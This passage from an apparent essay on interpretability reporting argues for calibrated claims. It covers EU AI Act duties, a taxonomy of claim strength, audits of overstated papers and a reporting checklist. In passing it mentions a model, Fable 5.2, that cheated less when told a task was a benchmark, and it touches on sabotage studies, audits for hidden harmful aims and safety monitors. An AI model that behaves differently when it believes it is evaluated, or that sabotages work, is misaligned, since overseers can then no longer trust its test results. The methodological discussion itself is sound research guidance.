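The rule spares regulators from deciding which settings are correct, but it measures only agreement, and results can agree without containing any information about the task. Mahale's random circuits with 1,000 or more connections each touched every attention head and MLP in the model, so they all produced the same statement and would pass at any tolerance. The rule should therefore require a null model as well. A company could also pass by listing very few choices, so someone else has to check the list.

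Mahale designed the rule for the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what providers of high-risk AI systems must document, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and the technical measures that help users interpret its outputs. Providers don't have to include circuits and could describe the system's design, goals and test results without any interpretability research. The rule therefore matters only if a provider offers a circuit as evidence.

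The European Commission's *Article 86* gives some people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Someone who is refused a loan would want to know which facts counted against them, and they can't learn that from a statement about early or late layers.

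Most of these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. It also lets smaller companies use a simplified documentation form. Article 86 of the Act isn't postponed, but it may have little effect before December 2027 because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are postponed.

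The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), the kind behind chatbots, comes closer to asking companies to state the limits of their claims. Companies that sign it must justify why they consider a model's risks acceptable and give the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "would no longer hold". They also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder to show only flattering examples.

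### Six kinds of claim

Joshi and colleagues use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests to distinguish the claims that recordings support from those that interventions support. The table extends this distinction to six kinds of claim, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. The numbers in the last column are invented.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Wording it permits |
|---|---|---|
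| Correlation | Recordings on new inputs, compared with a null model | "A probe at layer 12 predicts refusal on these prompts with 90% accuracy." |
| Effect of an intervention | A change to the activations, compared with random changes of the same size | "Adding this direction raises the refusal rate on these prompts from 10% to 60%." |
| Sufficiency on stated inputs | A run with the rest of the network switched off or replaced, in more than one way | "This circuit alone gives the model's answer on 95% of these 3,000 prompts." |
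| Uniqueness | A proof, or a search that would have found rivals | "No other circuit of up to five heads meets our criteria." |
| Generality | Samples from the whole range that the claim covers, or a tested reason to expect the rest to be similar | "The effect appeared in five of the six models we tested." |
| Absence | A check of every case, or a search with a known detection rate | "We found no such mechanism, using a search that finds 58% of planted ones." |

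The order is only rough. A researcher can show that an effect holds in ten models without knowing whether one circuit or several produce it. Part of a network can also be sufficient for an effect without being necessary, since another part may produce the same effect.

Some common verbs make it unclear which kind of claim a researcher is making. In their guide to classifying claims, Joshi and colleagues treat "encodes", "represents", "computes" and "stores" as very strong, because these verbs suggest that the researcher has found how the network works. Yet in the checklist at the end of the paper, they give "X encodes Y" as an example of a correlation, so readers can't be expected to agree on what "encodes" means. Researchers can avoid the problem by giving the measurement, such as the accuracy of the probe.

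"Faithful" is ambiguous too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as the network from one whose intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer. They define the second kind only for a stated set of inputs. A researcher who calls a circuit faithful should say which kind they tested and on which inputs.

Researchers should replace an overstated claim with a weaker one they can state confidently, rather than add "may" to it. If a researcher's only evidence is a probe, "refusal is decodable from this layer" is more accurate and tells the reader more than "this layer may encode refusal," which expresses doubt about a stronger claim.

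### How often do papers overstate their findings?

Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the classification under human oversight. Under this classification, 53.5% of the claims used wording that could suggest more than the method supports. Claims in abstracts were no more likely to do this than claims elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain it. Papers that searched for circuits had the highest rate.

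The figure depends heavily on the judge. When seven AI models classified the same claims from the same instructions, their rates ranged from 34% to 66%. The rate for Opus 4.5, one of the seven, fell to 42% when it worked from a single fixed prompt. Treating phrases like "the circuit" as just names for what the researchers found lowers the original 53.5% to 47%.

Joshi and colleagues warn against using any of these figures to measure how many findings are wrong. In their sample, one paper's claim to have fully reverse-engineered an algorithm counted as strong wording, but several groups have since replicated the paper's findings.

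In a second audit, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) searched ten papers for a section listing the assumptions their causal claims depend on. None had one, although six discussed some assumptions elsewhere. Lin and Liu also report finding no such section in a larger sample of 30 papers, but this adds little because the people who classified those papers read only the abstracts and basic details, so they would have missed a section in the main text.

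Lin and Liu also point out, more usefully, that a good score doesn't establish the assumptions behind it. For instance, if replacing a circuit's activations changes the model's answer, even a large change may have come through a normally dormant path. For the name-choosing circuit in GPT-2, Lin and Liu would want researchers to state their assumptions that no dormant path is involved, that the circuit includes every path that matters, and that comparing the scores of the two names captures the behaviour, and then to test at least the first two.

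### What to report

Lin and Liu want researchers to say whether a claim is causal, name the method that supports it, list its assumptions, test them or say what would count against them, and explain what follows if they fail. Joshi and colleagues add the alternatives that the evidence doesn't rule out, the settings that the researchers varied, and the range beyond which the claim doesn't apply. Together with the problems that other studies have found, these proposals suggest that a report should state:

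- The model and its exact version. Telling Fable 5.2 that a task was a benchmark sharply reduced its cheating, but telling Fable 5.1 hardly did.
- The inputs, including where they came from, how many were independent, and which ones the researchers used to form the explanation.
- The behaviour and how the researchers measured it. Scoring the right name above the wrong one is easier than matching the model's probabilities for every possible next word.
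- The method and its settings, including any that the researchers tried and dropped.
- How much of the behaviour, or of the network's activity, the explanation leaves out.
- What the same method finds in a null model.
- Which rival explanations the researchers tested, and which ones could still be true.
- Where the explanation failed, along with a random sample of cases to set beside any chosen examples.
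- A result that would show the claim to be wrong.

It is easy to satisfy the last item in name only, with a claim so vague that almost any result is compatible with it, such as "This direction is related to deception." A more useful claim is "Removing this direction will reduce false answers by at least ten percentage points on new prompts," because it could turn out to be wrong and anyone with the model can check it.

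The list also has to suit the claim. A researcher who reports only that a probe works on a certain kind of text doesn't need to search for rival circuits. One who claims that a network has no hidden aim needs to report a detection rate, which matters more for that claim than most other items on the list.

### Rewriting an overstated claim

Joshi and colleagues name two papers as models of careful wording. One, by Chaudhary and Geiger, reports that sparse autoencoders "struggle to reach baseline" in a test based on interventions. The other, by Kramár and colleagues, reports where probes for monitoring a model in real use fail to generalise. Caution is easier in both papers because they mostly describe how well a tool works and make fewer claims about what happens inside the network.

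Researchers who study mechanisms can state the limits of their claims just as precisely. Bayat Makou and colleagues stated how large a difference their tests could have missed, and Treutlein and colleagues limited their conclusion to overt sabotage by current Claude models. Mahale lists five conclusions that the GPT-2 results don't support and admits having believed two of them before breaking the results down by circuit size.

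Mahale's figures can also show what a rewritten claim looks like. An analyst who had tried only one combination of settings might have written:

> GPT-2 small uses a small circuit in its late layers to choose the right name.

"Uses" implies that the network relies on this circuit when it runs normally, and nothing in the sentence suggests that other settings would have given a different answer. With all the results available, the analyst could write:

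> We searched GPT-2 small for circuits that complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a coin to" with the right name. We tried 15,840 combinations of published settings, and 8,279 of them produced no circuit that met our threshold. Of the 2,899 small circuits we found, 74% were mainly in late layers, while 84% of the 3,686 large ones were mainly in early layers. Among circuits with the same number of connections, 27% of pairs differed in their main layers, compared with 38% for random circuits. The smallest circuits were right only about half the time, so they do not explain how the model succeeds. We have not shown that the model relies on any of these circuits, and we have not tested other models or tasks. If most small circuits found with new prompts were mainly in early or middle layers, our claim about small circuits would be wrong.

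This is much longer than the original, but it can be shortened to one sentence: "Where GPT-2 small seems to choose the name depends on how you search." That is as short as the overstated claim, and readers can still see from it that they shouldn't rely on the circuit's location.

### Can decision-makers use a qualified claim?

A company's board deciding whether to release a model may reasonably complain that a page of conditions doesn't answer its question. If careful researchers only ever say that it depends, the board may listen to someone who sounds more certain. Researchers can also be too cautious. If they have run a convincing intervention but report only a correlation, they withhold evidence the board could have used.

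Leaving out a qualification can change a decision. Suppose a board will delay a release if the risk of a hidden harmful aim is above 5%. In the earlier example where one model in ten was harmful, a clean audit left a risk of 2.3% if it detected 80% of harmful models, and 7.6% if it detected 30%. The board should release the model in the first case and delay in the second. "The audit found nothing" is true in both cases, so the board also needs to know the detection rate.

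A general warning such as "these results may not generalise" is less useful than a specific one because it applies to almost every finding. Lin and Liu accept that their proposed sections could become boilerplate, and they want reviewers to reject lists of assumptions that have no substance. Reviewers would need the time and knowledge to recognise such lists.

Decision-makers often don't need the strong claim. Someone who runs a monitor needs to know what share of dangerous actions it catches and how often it raises false alarms, not whether the model "represents" danger. Lin and Liu exempt papers that make no causal claims, so an engineer could report those two rates without listing causal assumptions.

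Researchers should also state the limits of the rates they report. Joshi and colleagues argue, against pragmatic interpretability, that success on a test task is informative only if there is reason to expect it to carry over. A monitor that worked well on last month's traffic may not keep working well, and knowing how it works could help its operator predict which changes will break it.

Researchers can answer most of the objection by using the first sentence to state the claim and the condition most likely to fail, and giving the settings and sample sizes later for people who want to check the work. The Code of Practice's requirement to say when a justification would stop holding is useful here because people then know when to check the claim again. If researchers have tested a probe only on English text in one version of a model, the conditions to watch for would include a new version and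 a launch in another language, both of which a manager who has never heard of a probe can notice.
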